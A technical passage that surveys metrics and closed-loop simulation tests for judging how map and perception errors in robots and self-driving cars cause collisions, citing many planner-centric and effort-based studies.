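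*OccWAM* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator evidence for another occupancy-based planner, but this one learned from expert driving, not by reinforcement learning. The system generates future occupancy and a trajectory together, and training penalizes it when the trajectory overlaps a predicted obstacle. The network could lower this penalty by moving the trajectory or by deleting the obstacle from the forecast, so Huang and colleagues prevent the penalty from directly changing the predicted occupancy.

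On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, OccWAM had a success rate of 77.3%, compared with 74.1% for the best listed planner without a world model. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the forecast may not be the reason for the gain. When the researchers cut the planner off from the forecast without retraining it, its collision rate on nuScenes logs rose from 0.07% to 0.23%. This shows that the planner relies on the forecast, but a planner trained without one might have had a collision rate below 0.23%.

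*Raw2Drive* uses reinforcement learning and world models in the CARLA simulator. It first trains a world model on privileged information from the simulator, which a real car would not have, as a step towards a policy that drives from raw sensor data.

### Testing with known collisions

None of these driving scores directly measures whether a world model can predict a crash. An engineer can test this before training a policy:

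1. Save the state of an independent simulator at a moment when a hazard is already in view. Run several actions from that state, and keep one that ends in a collision and one that does not.
2. Give the world model only the observations up to that moment, together with each action in turn.
3. Count the predicted collisions. For occupancy, a program can check whether the vehicle's footprint touches an occupied cell. For video, people can judge the clips without knowing the true outcome.
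4. Calculate $h$ and $f$ separately for different times before impact, kinds of obstacle and degrees of unfamiliarity in the action.

Because both actions start from the same scene, a model cannot do well only by recognising scenes that look dangerous. If it predicts a collision after both actions or after neither, it has failed to distinguish between the actions.

Engineers can also use the missed collisions to decide what to repair. If obstacles vanish or move aside, the model may need more accident data. If the predicted vehicle does not follow its trajectory, engineers should change how the model uses the action, for example by adding the geometric calculation from ReCast.

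Even with a high hit rate, the world model misses some collisions, and a policy can learn to exploit these misses in training just as it exploits gaps in a mapped wall. The engineer should therefore repeat the test after training by running the trajectories the policy now chooses in the independent simulator and counting how many of the resulting crashes the world model predicted.

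## Scoring map errors by their effect on the plan

Suppose a room contains 200 hazard cells, and two predicted maps each show 180 of them with no false alarms. Both maps score 180/200, or 0.90, on intersection over union (IoU), a measure of overlap. One map misses 20 cells in a far corner that the robot never enters. The other misses 20 cells across the only doorway, so a robot that uses this map to leave the room will drive into the hazard.

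The scores are equal because every cell counts the same, wherever it lies. This causes other problems too. If the true map has a pond of 10,000 cells and 100 posts of one cell each, a predicted map that shows the pond but misses every post scores 99%. If a predicted map puts a one-cell-thick wall one cell too far away, the overlap for that wall is zero, although with 5 cm cells most robots would take nearly the same route.

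Researchers in automated driving have therefore built scores that weight an error by its effect on the vehicle's movements. Most of these scores work on lists of detected objects, so an engineer has to adapt them for grids.

### Comparing the plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called planning KL-divergence. It requires running a planner twice on the same moment of a recorded drive, once with the true objects and once with the objects that a detector found. Their planner is a neural network that learned by imitating recorded vehicles, without reinforcement learning. For each quarter of a second up to four seconds ahead, it gives every 30 cm cell around the car a probability that the car will be there. The score is

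$$\sum_{\Delta} \sum_x p_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)},$$

where $p_\Delta(x)$ is the probability of being in cell $x$ after time $\Delta$ when the planner has the true objects, and $q_\Delta(x)$ is the same probability when it has the detected ones. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect detector scores zero.

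To find out which errors matter most, Philion and colleagues removed true objects one at a time and recomputed the score. The objects with the largest effect were not always the closest. They also placed a false object, 1 metre square, at each point of a grid around the car. The most damaging positions were largely along the car's most likely path.

They then asked people which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes with artificial errors in which planning KL-divergence disagreed with the nuScenes detection score. That score combines average precision, which rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones, with the errors in each object's position, size, heading and speed. Of 730 responses, 79% matched planning KL-divergence. The participants were online workers, and some left comments suggesting that they had misunderstood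 the task. The test measured which errors look dangerous to people and did not count collisions.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Any change of plan therefore raises the score, even a harmless one. These made-up cases, each with a single decision between two options, show how misleading this can be:

| Situation | Plan from the true map | Plan from the predicted map | Score |
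|---|---|---|---|
| **A blocked doorway looks open** | 95% stop, 5% drive through | 10% stop, 90% drive through | 2.0 |
| **A pillar is safe to pass on either side** | 90% left, 10% right | 10% left, 90% right | 1.8 |
| **A blocked doorway looks possibly open** | 100% stop | 90% stop, 10% drive through | 0.1 |

Passing the pillar on the other side is harmless, but it scores almost as high as driving into the blocked doorway. The last case scores very low because the formula weights each option by its probability in the true plan, and the true plan never uses the doorway. Yet a reinforcement-learning policy that samples its actions from the predicted plan would have a 10% chance of crashing.

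Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, make a similar point, that the score measures a plan's distance from the true plan and doesn't show whether the plan is safe. They tested a rule that keeps every detection close to the car or on a collision course with it, even if the detector has little confidence in it. In one scene, the rule restored a bus that the detector had discarded, and the planned path became safer. But the rule also let in many false objects, and the detector's average score over ten recorded sequences got slightly worse, rising from 79.0 to 81.4 at best. An engineer who used only this score would have rejected the rule, and the detector would still have discarded the bus.

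### Comparing preferences between actions

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, look at the planner's reasons for its choice as well as the choice itself. Their score applies to planners that give each action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let $a^*$ be the best action in the true scene and $a$ any action the planner considered. The planner's preference for $a^*$ over $a$ is the difference between their expected utilities. The score is the largest drop in this preference when the predicted scene replaces the true one:

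$$\min_{a}\Big\{\big[U_{\text{pred}}(a^*) - U_{\text{pred}}(a)\big] - \big[U_{\text{true}}(a^*) - U_{\text{true}}(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

It is never above zero, because $a$ can be $a^*$ itself.

They illustrate it with a car 2 metres wide approaching a traffic cone that lies somewhere on a line across the road. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't. In the true scene, the cone is equally likely to be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the car's centreline, so driving on has a two-thirds chance of hitting it and an expected utility of −6.7. Braking is therefore better by 1.7. The perception system wrongly places the cone within half a metre of the centreline, where driving on would certainly hit it, so braking appears better by 5. The car brakes either way, and the score is zero because the error only strengthens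 the preference for the right action.

In another version, the cone is 2 to 3 metres to the side, but the perception system places it in front of the car, so the car brakes hard unnecessarily. The preference for driving on drops from 5 to −5, which gives a score of −10.

The score can be the same for a false alarm and a missed hazard. Suppose that hitting the cone has a utility of −1,000. A false alarm that makes the car brake lowers the preference for driving on from 5 to −995. A missed cone that makes the car drive on lowers the preference for braking from 995 to −5. Both errors score −1,000, but the car loses 5 units of utility from the false alarm and 995 from the missed cone. An engineer who has the true map can calculate these losses directly as the difference in utility, in the true scene, between the best plan and the plan made from the predicted map. Passing a pillar on the other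 side counts as no loss by this measure.

Li and Yang's score captures effects that distance alone would not show. In one test, they removed a stationary vehicle in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s. Planning KL-divergence was worse the closer the missed vehicle was. For a car with gentle brakes that needs about 30 metres to stop, Li and Yang's score was instead worst when the vehicle was 30 metres away. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the vehicle even if the detector had found it, so missing it changed less. They also tested a car with stronger brakes that can stop in about 20 metres. The effect of missing the same object can therefore differ greatly between vehicles.

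Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors. For each pair, Li and Yang's score disagreed with one of three other scores. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score 61% of the time when it disagreed with planning KL-divergence, and 82% of the time when it disagreed with the nuScenes detection score. Some of the disagreements came from scenes in which the car should stay still. In those scenes, planning KL-divergence can be high because of places the car is very unlikely to go, since $p\ln(p/q)$ becomes large as $q$ approaches zero, even if $p$ is small.

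Their main tests used a conventional, road-tested planner, but they also applied the score to Philion and colleagues' neural planner by using its output probabilities in place of utilities. The same substitution would work for a reinforcement-learning policy that outputs action probabilities. Many training methods also estimate the total future reward for each action, which is closer to a utility. With either choice, the score depends on how good the learned policy or estimate is.

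### Measuring the effort to avoid a collision

A third approach needs no planner. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error, with separate measures for false alarms and missed objects. If the car closes on an object at speed $\Delta v$, the gap is $R$ and the reaction time is $\tau$, the braking needed to avoid contact with an object moving at constant speed is

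$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,\tau)}.$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary object 25 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, has to brake at about 2.3 m/s². If the object is 10 metres away, the car has to brake at about 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

The score for a missed object is the highest braking demand while the detector misses it. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical at 4 m/s² or more. The score for a false alarm is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the false object lasts, which gives a speed in m/s, and 2.5 m/s or more is critical. One false object about 20 metres ahead never required braking above 1.6 m/s², but it lasted for 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s.

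The worst false alarm in the nuScenes data scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. The recorded car never reacted to the false object, so the braking demand kept adding up long after a braking car would have stopped. These speeds therefore don't predict how much a car would slow down.

Another measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. In one scene, the detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames. The required braking reached the 10 m/s² cap, but a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the car. This calculation does not account for whether the neighbouring lane is free.

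Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether a collision is possible. They draw an ellipse around the positions each vehicle could reach with ordinary acceleration, and score the error only if the two ellipses overlap within five seconds. The ellipses don't account for lanes or kerbs, and after five seconds each extends about 26 metres to either side, so the check lets through 98% of missed objects and 93% of false alarms. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were off the self-driving car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which assumes that each vehicle keeps moving as it does now, let through only 2% of missed objects and 1% of false alarms, but it can overlook collisions that a later turn would cause.

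Even with the loose check, 65 to 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds. These are the counts for cars on nuScenes, where each count is one object that the system missed or invented over one or more frames:

| System | Missed objects | Critical misses | False alarms | Critical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB3DMOT** | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| **CenterPoint** | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
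| **BEVFusion** | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

BEVFusion had by far the fewest critical false alarms but the most critical misses. A single combined score could hide this trade-off. CenterPoint had more false alarms than AB3DMOT but fewer critical ones. Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three systems, but the systems' confidence scores are not on the same scale, so the ranking might change if the thresholds were chosen to give equal numbers of misses.

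### Do the scores predict driving?

A score based on the plan should predict driving performance better than one that ignores it. Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight kinds of laser-based object detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They put each one into the same driving system, which drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. The system's planner, PlanT, is a neural network that learned from an expert driver's examples, not by reinforcement learning.

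For each detector, they compared several scores with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and with the number of collisions. They obtained the planner-based scores by making one plan from the true objects and another from the detected ones, and measuring the distance between the two paths. These are the correlations, without their signs, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

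| Score | With driving score | With collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes detection score** | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| **Average precision** | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| **Average distance between plans** | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| **Average precision with heading** | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| **Distance between the plans' end points** | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision weighted toward nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.96. Both planner-based scores did worse than ordinary average precision, so Schreier and colleagues caution against relying on planner-based scores alone.

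The caution is justified, but the result is not conclusive. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.92, which overlaps with the interval for 0.90 (0.74 to 0.97). The real uncertainty is larger because the two versions of each detector resemble each other. Schreier and colleagues also tested only distances between plans, so planning KL-divergence and the utility-based score might do better or worse. They used only one planner, and note that another might rely on different features of the detected objects.

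The choice of detectors also favours general scores. If some detectors are better than others at everything, almost any sensible score will rank them correctly. It is harder to choose between two detectors that have the same average precision but make errors in different places, as in the two maps of the room. A fair test of planner-based scores would include many such pairs.

Schreier and colleagues also calculated every score on routes that the system itself had driven. An engineer who uses another driver's recordings has to score the detector in places the robot might never visit, so the correlations could be lower. The scores are attractive in practice because they took about four minutes to calculate, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

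Later work supports parts of this result. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of theirs in which collision rates in simulation had a correlation of 0.70 with average precision and 0.81 with the nuScenes detection score. The correlation rose to 0.93 when they added a measure of whether each predicted box, as seen from the car, fully covers the real object and is no farther away than the object. Their comparison includes no planner-based score, so it does not test the more surprising part of Schreier and colleagues' finding. But it suggests that simple geometry can make a score much more relevant to safety.

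The choice of planner can greatly affect the results. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran two planners on the same driving events and reports that, when given the true objects, one succeeded in 89.7% of the events and the other in only 56.8%. Because the weaker planner fails so often even without detection errors, a better detector can improve its results only to a limited extent.

Collision scores from recorded data can also be poor predictors of how well a whole driving policy performs in simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods. An overall score on recorded drives had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker relationship between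 errors on recorded data and performance in simulation than earlier studies had. Using a measure of the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%.

### Scoring a grid

Planning KL-divergence is the easiest of these scores to adapt. Philion and colleagues' planner already receives the objects as shapes drawn on a grid, so an engineer can give such a planner the true and predicted maps instead. The engineer can compare a reinforcement-learning policy's action probabilities on the two maps. Comparing only the next action may miss a problem, because the policy may go straight ahead on both maps and turn away from the hazard only later. It is therefore better to let the policy drive for a few simulated seconds on each map and compare the paths.

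A policy trained only on predicted maps may also behave strangely on a true map, which has sharper edges and none of the usual specks. Some of the difference between its paths on the two maps would then come from the unfamiliar input. To reduce this effect, the engineer can instead add the missed hazards to the predicted map one at a time. If adding a missed post changes the path, that error matters to this policy at this moment.

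Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, developed a similar test that does not need the true objects. They place an imaginary object at each point of a grid on the ground and check whether the planner's action changes. If $\pi(S)$ is the action chosen in scene $S$, the sensitive places are

$$\{x : \pi(S \cup \{\text{object at } x\}) \ne \pi(S)\}.$$

For the braking controller in their main tests, these places form a corridor in front of the car. The corridor depends on the car's speed and path, shortens when the car is already slowing down, and disappears when it is braking as hard as it can. Their system then examines the image at high resolution only around these places and around the detections that led to the current action. Using 22 to 27% of the pixels, it chose the same action on 97.5 to 98.7% of frames as a system that processed the whole image at high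 resolution. An object that the high-resolution detector misses doesn't count as an error, because the comparison is with that detector's output rather than the true scene.

An engineer can score a grid by counting only the missed hazard cells in the sensitive places. In the room from the start of this section, an imaginary obstacle in the doorway would make the robot stop, while one in the far corner would not affect its plan. The first map would therefore score 0 and the second 20.

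The imaginary obstacles should be as large as real ones, because a policy may ignore a single marked cell. Testing them one at a time can also miss combinations, such as three crates side by side that block a corridor when one alone would leave room to pass. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that such combinations cannot matter for certain braking controllers and for planners that choose from a fixed set of paths, but a reinforcement-learning policy has no such guarantee.

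The effort-based measures need more adaptation, because they apply to whole objects with a position and a speed. On a grid, software could group neighbouring missed cells into one object and calculate the braking demand from the nearest cell. It would also need a rule for objects predicted slightly out of place. Kaul and colleagues match a detection to a real object only if their centres are within 2 metres of each other, so they count an object as missed if its detection is 2.1 metres off, even though a planner might cope with that error.

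### Ranking maps and finding frames to inspect

These scores are mainly useful for ranking candidate maps for a given policy and finding moments worth a closer look. If a robot has recorded 100,000 frames, an engineer can inspect the few hundred with the highest scores and see whether they involve glass doors, low steps or something else. Some low-scoring frames are also worth inspecting, since the blocked doorway with a 10% chance of a crash scored only 0.1.

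None of the scores can give a collision rate. A planning KL-divergence of 2 does not correspond to any number of collisions per hour, and Kaul and colleagues state that their measures are not suitable for safety certification. The scores are calculated from the vehicle's recorded position, so the policy's actions cannot affect what happens next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a robot corrects a bad plan half a second later, when the hazard appears on the map, or hits a wall after a series of small steering errors.

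Each score also applies to only one policy. For a policy with a goal in the far corner of the room, the first map would be the dangerous one. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Effort-based measures do not use a planner, but they depend on the vehicle's recorded speed and position, which will differ under a new policy.

When both the map network and the policy have changed, the engineer should score the old and new maps with the old policy, then with the new one. The ranking may reverse if the new policy trained on the new map, because it may have learned to drive through the gaps in that map.

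## Testing the policy with the predicted map and the true map

An engineer can find out how many crashes map errors cause by running the same policy twice from each start in a simulator, once with the predicted map and once with the true map. Because these tests are closed-loop, they also show how a robot recovers from a map error or makes it worse.

### Running each start twice

1. Fix the policy, and choose starts and goals in places that neither the policy nor the map network saw in training.
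2. Use the same random seed for both runs from a start, so that the sensor noise, the pedestrians and any randomness in the policy's choices match.
3. Run the policy with the predicted map, which the network updates as the robot moves.
4. Run it again with the true map, at the same resolution and with the same labels.
5. In both runs, count a crash when the robot's body touches a hazard in the world, whatever the map shows.

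The pedestrians, the sensors and the policy should each have their own stream of random numbers. With a shared stream, the pedestrians could behave differently as soon as the robot took a different route.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 starts, the policy crashes with both maps from 60, with only the predicted map from 38, and with only the true map from 6. Its crash rate is 9.8% with the predicted map and 6.6% with the true one, so map errors add 3.2 percentage points. A better map would probably not prevent the 60 crashes with both maps, which need another remedy, such as more training or a lower speed. The 6 crashes with only the true map may be due to chance, or a false obstacle on the predicted map may have kept the robot out of a tight gap.

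Using the same starts makes the comparison more precise, because a start that is hard with both maps doesn't affect the difference. In this example, the 95% interval is 3.2 ± 1.3 points, but it would be 3.2 ± 2.4 with different starts for each map. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, 57 matched pairs are typically enough to detect a difference of 20 points. Smaller differences need many more runs. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 independent runs per policy for distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70%.

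The true map should normally show only the cells the robot has observed. If it also shows the rooms behind closed doors, the robot has information that no sensor could have given it, and the difference between the two runs no longer measures map errors alone. *How To Not Train Your Dragon* (2023), which tests an object-finding robot that doesn't use reinforcement learning, notes that a robot that knows where objects are in unexplored areas is close to an oracle. If the network also predicts hidden space, a third run with the complete true map can measure how much the robot would benefit from better predictions of that space.

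The comparison can also be distorted if the policy has adapted to errors in the predicted maps. Suppose the network always draws walls 10 cm too thick. The policy can learn to brush past the drawn walls, because the real walls are still 10 cm away. Given the true map, it would pass just as close to the real walls and scrape them. The difference between the two crash rates would then understate the harm from map errors, and could even be negative.

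To check for this, the engineer can train and test a second policy on true maps, which shows how well the robot could navigate with a perfect map. Alternatively, the engineer can train one policy on both kinds of map. *FOM-Nav* (2025), another object-finding system, trains on 490,000 steps with true image labels and 270,000 with automatic ones. Per step, the automatic labels were more useful, because they resemble what the robot receives in use.

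A test with true data can also show that perception is not the main problem. In *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (2020), a reinforcement-learning policy chose where a robot should search for an object. Even with true object labels, the robot failed in about 27% of runs, mostly because it never found the object.

### Correcting one kind of error at a time

The simulator has both maps, so before each action it can correct one kind of error in the predicted map and leave the rest. Correcting the robot's position first makes sense because position errors cause both missed hazards and false alarms. The engineer can then run the policy once with all missed hazards added and once with all false alarms removed. If the robot no longer crashes when the missed hazards are added, a missed hazard probably contributed to the crash.

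Two kinds of error can also cause a crash together. For example, a false alarm may make a safe doorway look blocked on the map, so the policy takes another doorway, where the map fails to show a step. Correcting either error prevents this crash, so the crash counts toward both corrections, and the shares of crashes they prevent can add up to more than 100%. To find such crashes, the engineer can start with the true map and add one kind of error at a time. If neither kind causes the crash alone, the combination caused it.

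Correcting the map from the start of a run may send the robot along a completely different route. To explain a particular crash, it is better to save the simulator's state a few seconds before contact and correct the map from there.

In *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Joint Localization, Perception, and Prediction* (2021), Phillips, Martinez and colleagues used an early version of this method to study position errors in self-driving cars. They took recorded city drives and shifted the car's estimated position by up to half a metre in each direction and its heading by up to 1.5°. A conventional planner then planned the next five seconds. With the exact position, 2.92% of the planned paths collided with another road user. This rose to 3.17% when only the planner had the wrong position, and to 3.51% when the network that detects other road users and predicts their movements also had the wrong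 position. More than half of the increase therefore came from worse detection and prediction.

Errors in heading did more harm than errors in position. A heading error of 1.5° moves the car about 65 cm sideways over 25 metres, the distance it typically covered in five seconds. In one scene, a heading error of that size and a 10 cm shift in position took the car into the oncoming lane, where it hit a vehicle that had been out of view at the start.

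The car followed its first plan for the full five seconds, with no chance to correct the error, and the other road users kept to their recorded paths, so the test was not closed-loop.

A policy that uses only a small map of the robot's immediate surroundings should be less sensitive to position errors, because building that map requires an accurate estimate only of recent movement. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) gives its policy this kind of map. If correcting the position still prevents many crashes for such a policy, the engineer should look for a fault in how the software builds the local map.

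### How one error leads to others

An early map error can change the robot's route, and the new route determines which errors it encounters next. In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated homes, using robots that search for objects without reinforcement learning. They replaced the depth sensor of an existing system, VLFM, with a network that predicts depth from camera images. The predicted distances were wrong by about 10% on average, but the success rate fell from 68.2% to 10.8%.

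To find the reason, they built two maps for each of 120 paths the robot had taken, one from sensor depth and one from predicted depth. The predictions put the same wall in slightly different places from different angles, so walls on the map grew thicker until they closed the gaps between them. VLFM explores by driving to frontiers, the edges between observed free space and unknown space. On 114 of the 120 paths, the map from predicted depth lost all its frontiers, often while the robot was still turning on the spot at the start. The map from sensor depth never lost all its frontiers. With no frontier left, the robot stopped, so it never got the views that could have corrected the map.

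Testing the network on a recording from a robot with a depth sensor would not show this failure. The recorded robot drives on through the doorway and takes pictures that a robot using the predicted map would never have taken, and the network can score well on all of them.

Huang and colleagues raised VLFM's success rate to 61.7% without improving the depth predictions. They let later views erase obstacles from the map, and when no frontier remained, they sent the robot to new viewpoints inside known free space. In their own system, limiting the robot to frontiers lowered success by 4.5 points with accurate sensor depth and by 37.5 points with predicted depth. Testing only with sensor depth would have made the extra viewpoints look almost unnecessary.

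These results cover false alarms and success rates, but not crashes. In the simulator, a robot can carry on after bumping into something, and the system marks an obstacle based on the bump. Letting a later view erase an obstacle could also be dangerous if that view misses a thin chair leg.

A missed hazard can also cause a collision after the map is correct again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead temporarily disappear from a simulated car's perception. When it was missing for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving, the car collided in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, so a frame-by-frame score would have marked the map correct at the moment of impact. The car collided because its controller treated the vehicle as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late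 on average.

*AirPlayground* (2026) gives further evidence that average error can be a poor guide to closed-loop results. It compares the paths that drone policies predicted near obstacles with an expert's paths. The drone later hit the obstacle in 37.2% of cases where the predicted path passed closer to it than the expert's, compared with 13.1% where the predicted path left more room, although the average prediction error was similar.

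### One underwater robot, several maps

Dong and colleagues tested how different maps affect the same underwater robot as it explores simulated oyster reefs. Their system, AquaBEV-Nav, takes its planning and control from an earlier system described in *CORAL* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Coverage is the share of oyster clusters for which the robot sees at least 60% of the area. Dong and colleagues changed only the network that produces the map. All versions received true labels for the oysters, so the runs differ mainly in where the maps place solid structure.

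| Map network | Structure found per frame | Structure overlap per frame | Coverage | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth Anything V2** | 65.2% | 10.0% | 59.6% | 0 |
| **TPVFormer** | 18.0% | 11.0% | 68.3% | 0 |
| **SurroundOcc** | 24.5% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 0 |
| **GaussianFormer** | 71.5% | 27.6% | 43.2% | 0 |
| **AquaBEV-Nav** | 56.3% | 37.5% | 89.0% | 0 |

The map with the highest overlap gave the best coverage, but the coverage ranking of the other four was almost the reverse of their overlap ranking. Across all five, the rank correlation between overlap and coverage was only 0.1. Measuring overlap on the combined maps that the planner uses doesn't explain the mismatch. With one method of combining frames, GaussianFormer's map had the highest overlap of the five (44.7%), although the robot using GaussianFormer covered the least.

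The collision counts are a poor measure of map quality, since the robot had no collisions even with a network that found only 18% of the structure. A robot that explores less also has fewer chances to hit something, so collisions per metre would be a fairer measure. The controller seems to affect collisions more than the map does. Wu and colleagues ran their system with true depth and true labels, and it covered 94.3% of the clusters without a collision. With a simpler controller and the same true data, it covered 91.4% but collided 24 times.

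The 94.3% is also the closest figure to a result on the true map. Using it that way would mean that map errors reduce AquaBEV-Nav's coverage by about 5 points. This estimate is rough because the 94.3% comes from the earlier experiment. The ten reefs also appear to include the six that supplied training images, so the learned maps may be better there than in a new reef.

### Collisions per kilometre indoors

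Few benchmarks for indoor navigation count collisions. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) does, using 3D scans of real buildings, with 800 scenes for training and 50 for the final test. A simulated robot receives camera images and the direction and distance to a goal 4 to 8 metres away along the shortest route. When it reaches the goal, it gets another, up to 32 in a row. The simulator registers a collision and ends the run when the robot moves less far than commanded.

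The policies act on images directly and have no map. Some also receive a depth image, either the true one or one that a network predicts from the camera image, and this is the closest equivalent to a predicted map. These are the results in the test scenes:

| Policy | Training | Reached the first goal | Goals per run | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViNT** | Recorded paths | 9% | 0.1 | 465 |
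| **NoMaD** | Recorded paths | 75% | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| **NoMaD with collision examples** | Recorded paths | 76% | 4.6 | 25.8 |
| **PPO** | Reinforcement learning | 82% | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| **DD-PPO** | Reinforcement learning | 89% | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| **DD-PPO with predicted depth** | Reinforcement learning | 93% | 20.8 | 3.6 |
| **DD-PPO with true depth** | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 23.0 | 1.8 |

The policies trained by reinforcement learning collided less often than those trained on recorded paths, although the recordings would amount to about 828 hours of driving. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to practice in the simulator. A policy that learns only from safe recordings never has to recover from its own mistakes. Adding recordings of collisions lowered NoMaD's collision rate by about a sixth.

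They also trained a policy by constrained reinforcement learning, with a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.0001 on the expected cost. The policy still collided 13.7 times per kilometre in the test scenes, only slightly less often than a policy trained with ordinary PPO.

The policy with true depth had half the collision rate of the policy with predicted depth. Each policy was trained on the same kind of depth it was tested with, so this difference measures the benefit of better depth after retraining. It does not show how an existing policy would react if it were given perfect depth images. The policy with true depth still collided about once every 560 metres, and better depth predictions alone are unlikely to remove those collisions.

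### How many runs are enough

If a robot crashes with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of no crash in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ clean runs is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, so showing that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a crash. If one crash occurs, the engineer needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

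The limit is very loose when there are few runs. After ten runs without a collision, the formula gives 26%, and the slightly different interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reaches 28%. A robot that had no collisions in ten reefs could therefore still collide in about one in four new reefs.

The limit is also looser if the engineer tests many systems at once, because one of them may do well by luck. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) allows for this when it compares 25 policies with a reference on 3,000 shared scenarios. Even if a policy and the reference have the same outcome in every scenario, the policy's success rate could still be up to 0.23 percentage points lower. For a single policy, the $3/n$ rule would give a limit of 0.10 points.

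All these figures assume independent runs, and runs in one building are not independent. They share the same glass doors, lighting and floor, so if the network misses a door once, it will probably miss it again. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that $n$ runs are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per building and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same building. With 30 buildings, 1,000 runs in each and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 runs are worth only about 300. The upper limit on the crash rate is then roughly 1%, not 0.01%.

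The strength of a claim about new buildings depends mostly on the number of buildings tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robot hands, where a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects rather than the number of attempts. If a robot has no crash in 30 buildings, it could still crash in up to about 10% of similar buildings under the same test.

A similar problem arises when a robot carries out several jobs without a reset, because each job starts from whatever state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence between its jobs. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections for dependence can be unreliable with few runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) accepts repeated trials in a few types of environment for comparing policies, provided that every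 policy is tested often enough in each type. Such a comparison gives little evidence about how the policies would compare in other types of environment.

Deliberately searching for failures can find crashes in far fewer runs, but the share of crashes among the cases tried does not measure the policy's overall crash rate.

### Imitating a network's errors cheaply

Tens of thousands of runs take a long time if the simulator has to produce realistic sensor data and run the real network at every step. A perception error model replaces both tasks. It takes the true scene and returns what the network would probably have output, including errors.

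Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, built such a model for laser-based object detectors in CARLA. For each object, a small neural network takes inputs such as the object's true position, its size and how much of it is hidden from the sensor. The network returns the probability that the detector finds the object and a distribution for the error in the detected position. They trained the network on the real detector's output from simulated drives.

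On a laptop processor, the simulation took 0.087 seconds per frame with the model and 1.644 seconds with one of the real detectors. At those speeds, 30,000 runs of 500 frames each would take about 15 days with the model and about 285 days with the detector.

They then tested a car with a conventional planner on a large set of CARLA routes:

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
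| **Collisions with vehicles** | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| **Median time between collisions** | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| **Average share of route completed** | 82% | 94% | 91% |

Testing with perfect perception would have missed more than half of the collisions. The error model led to about as many collisions as the real detector, but the car got further along its routes with the model. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, while the model never produces false alarms. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a later model that simulates false alarms as well as missed objects and errors in objects' size and position.

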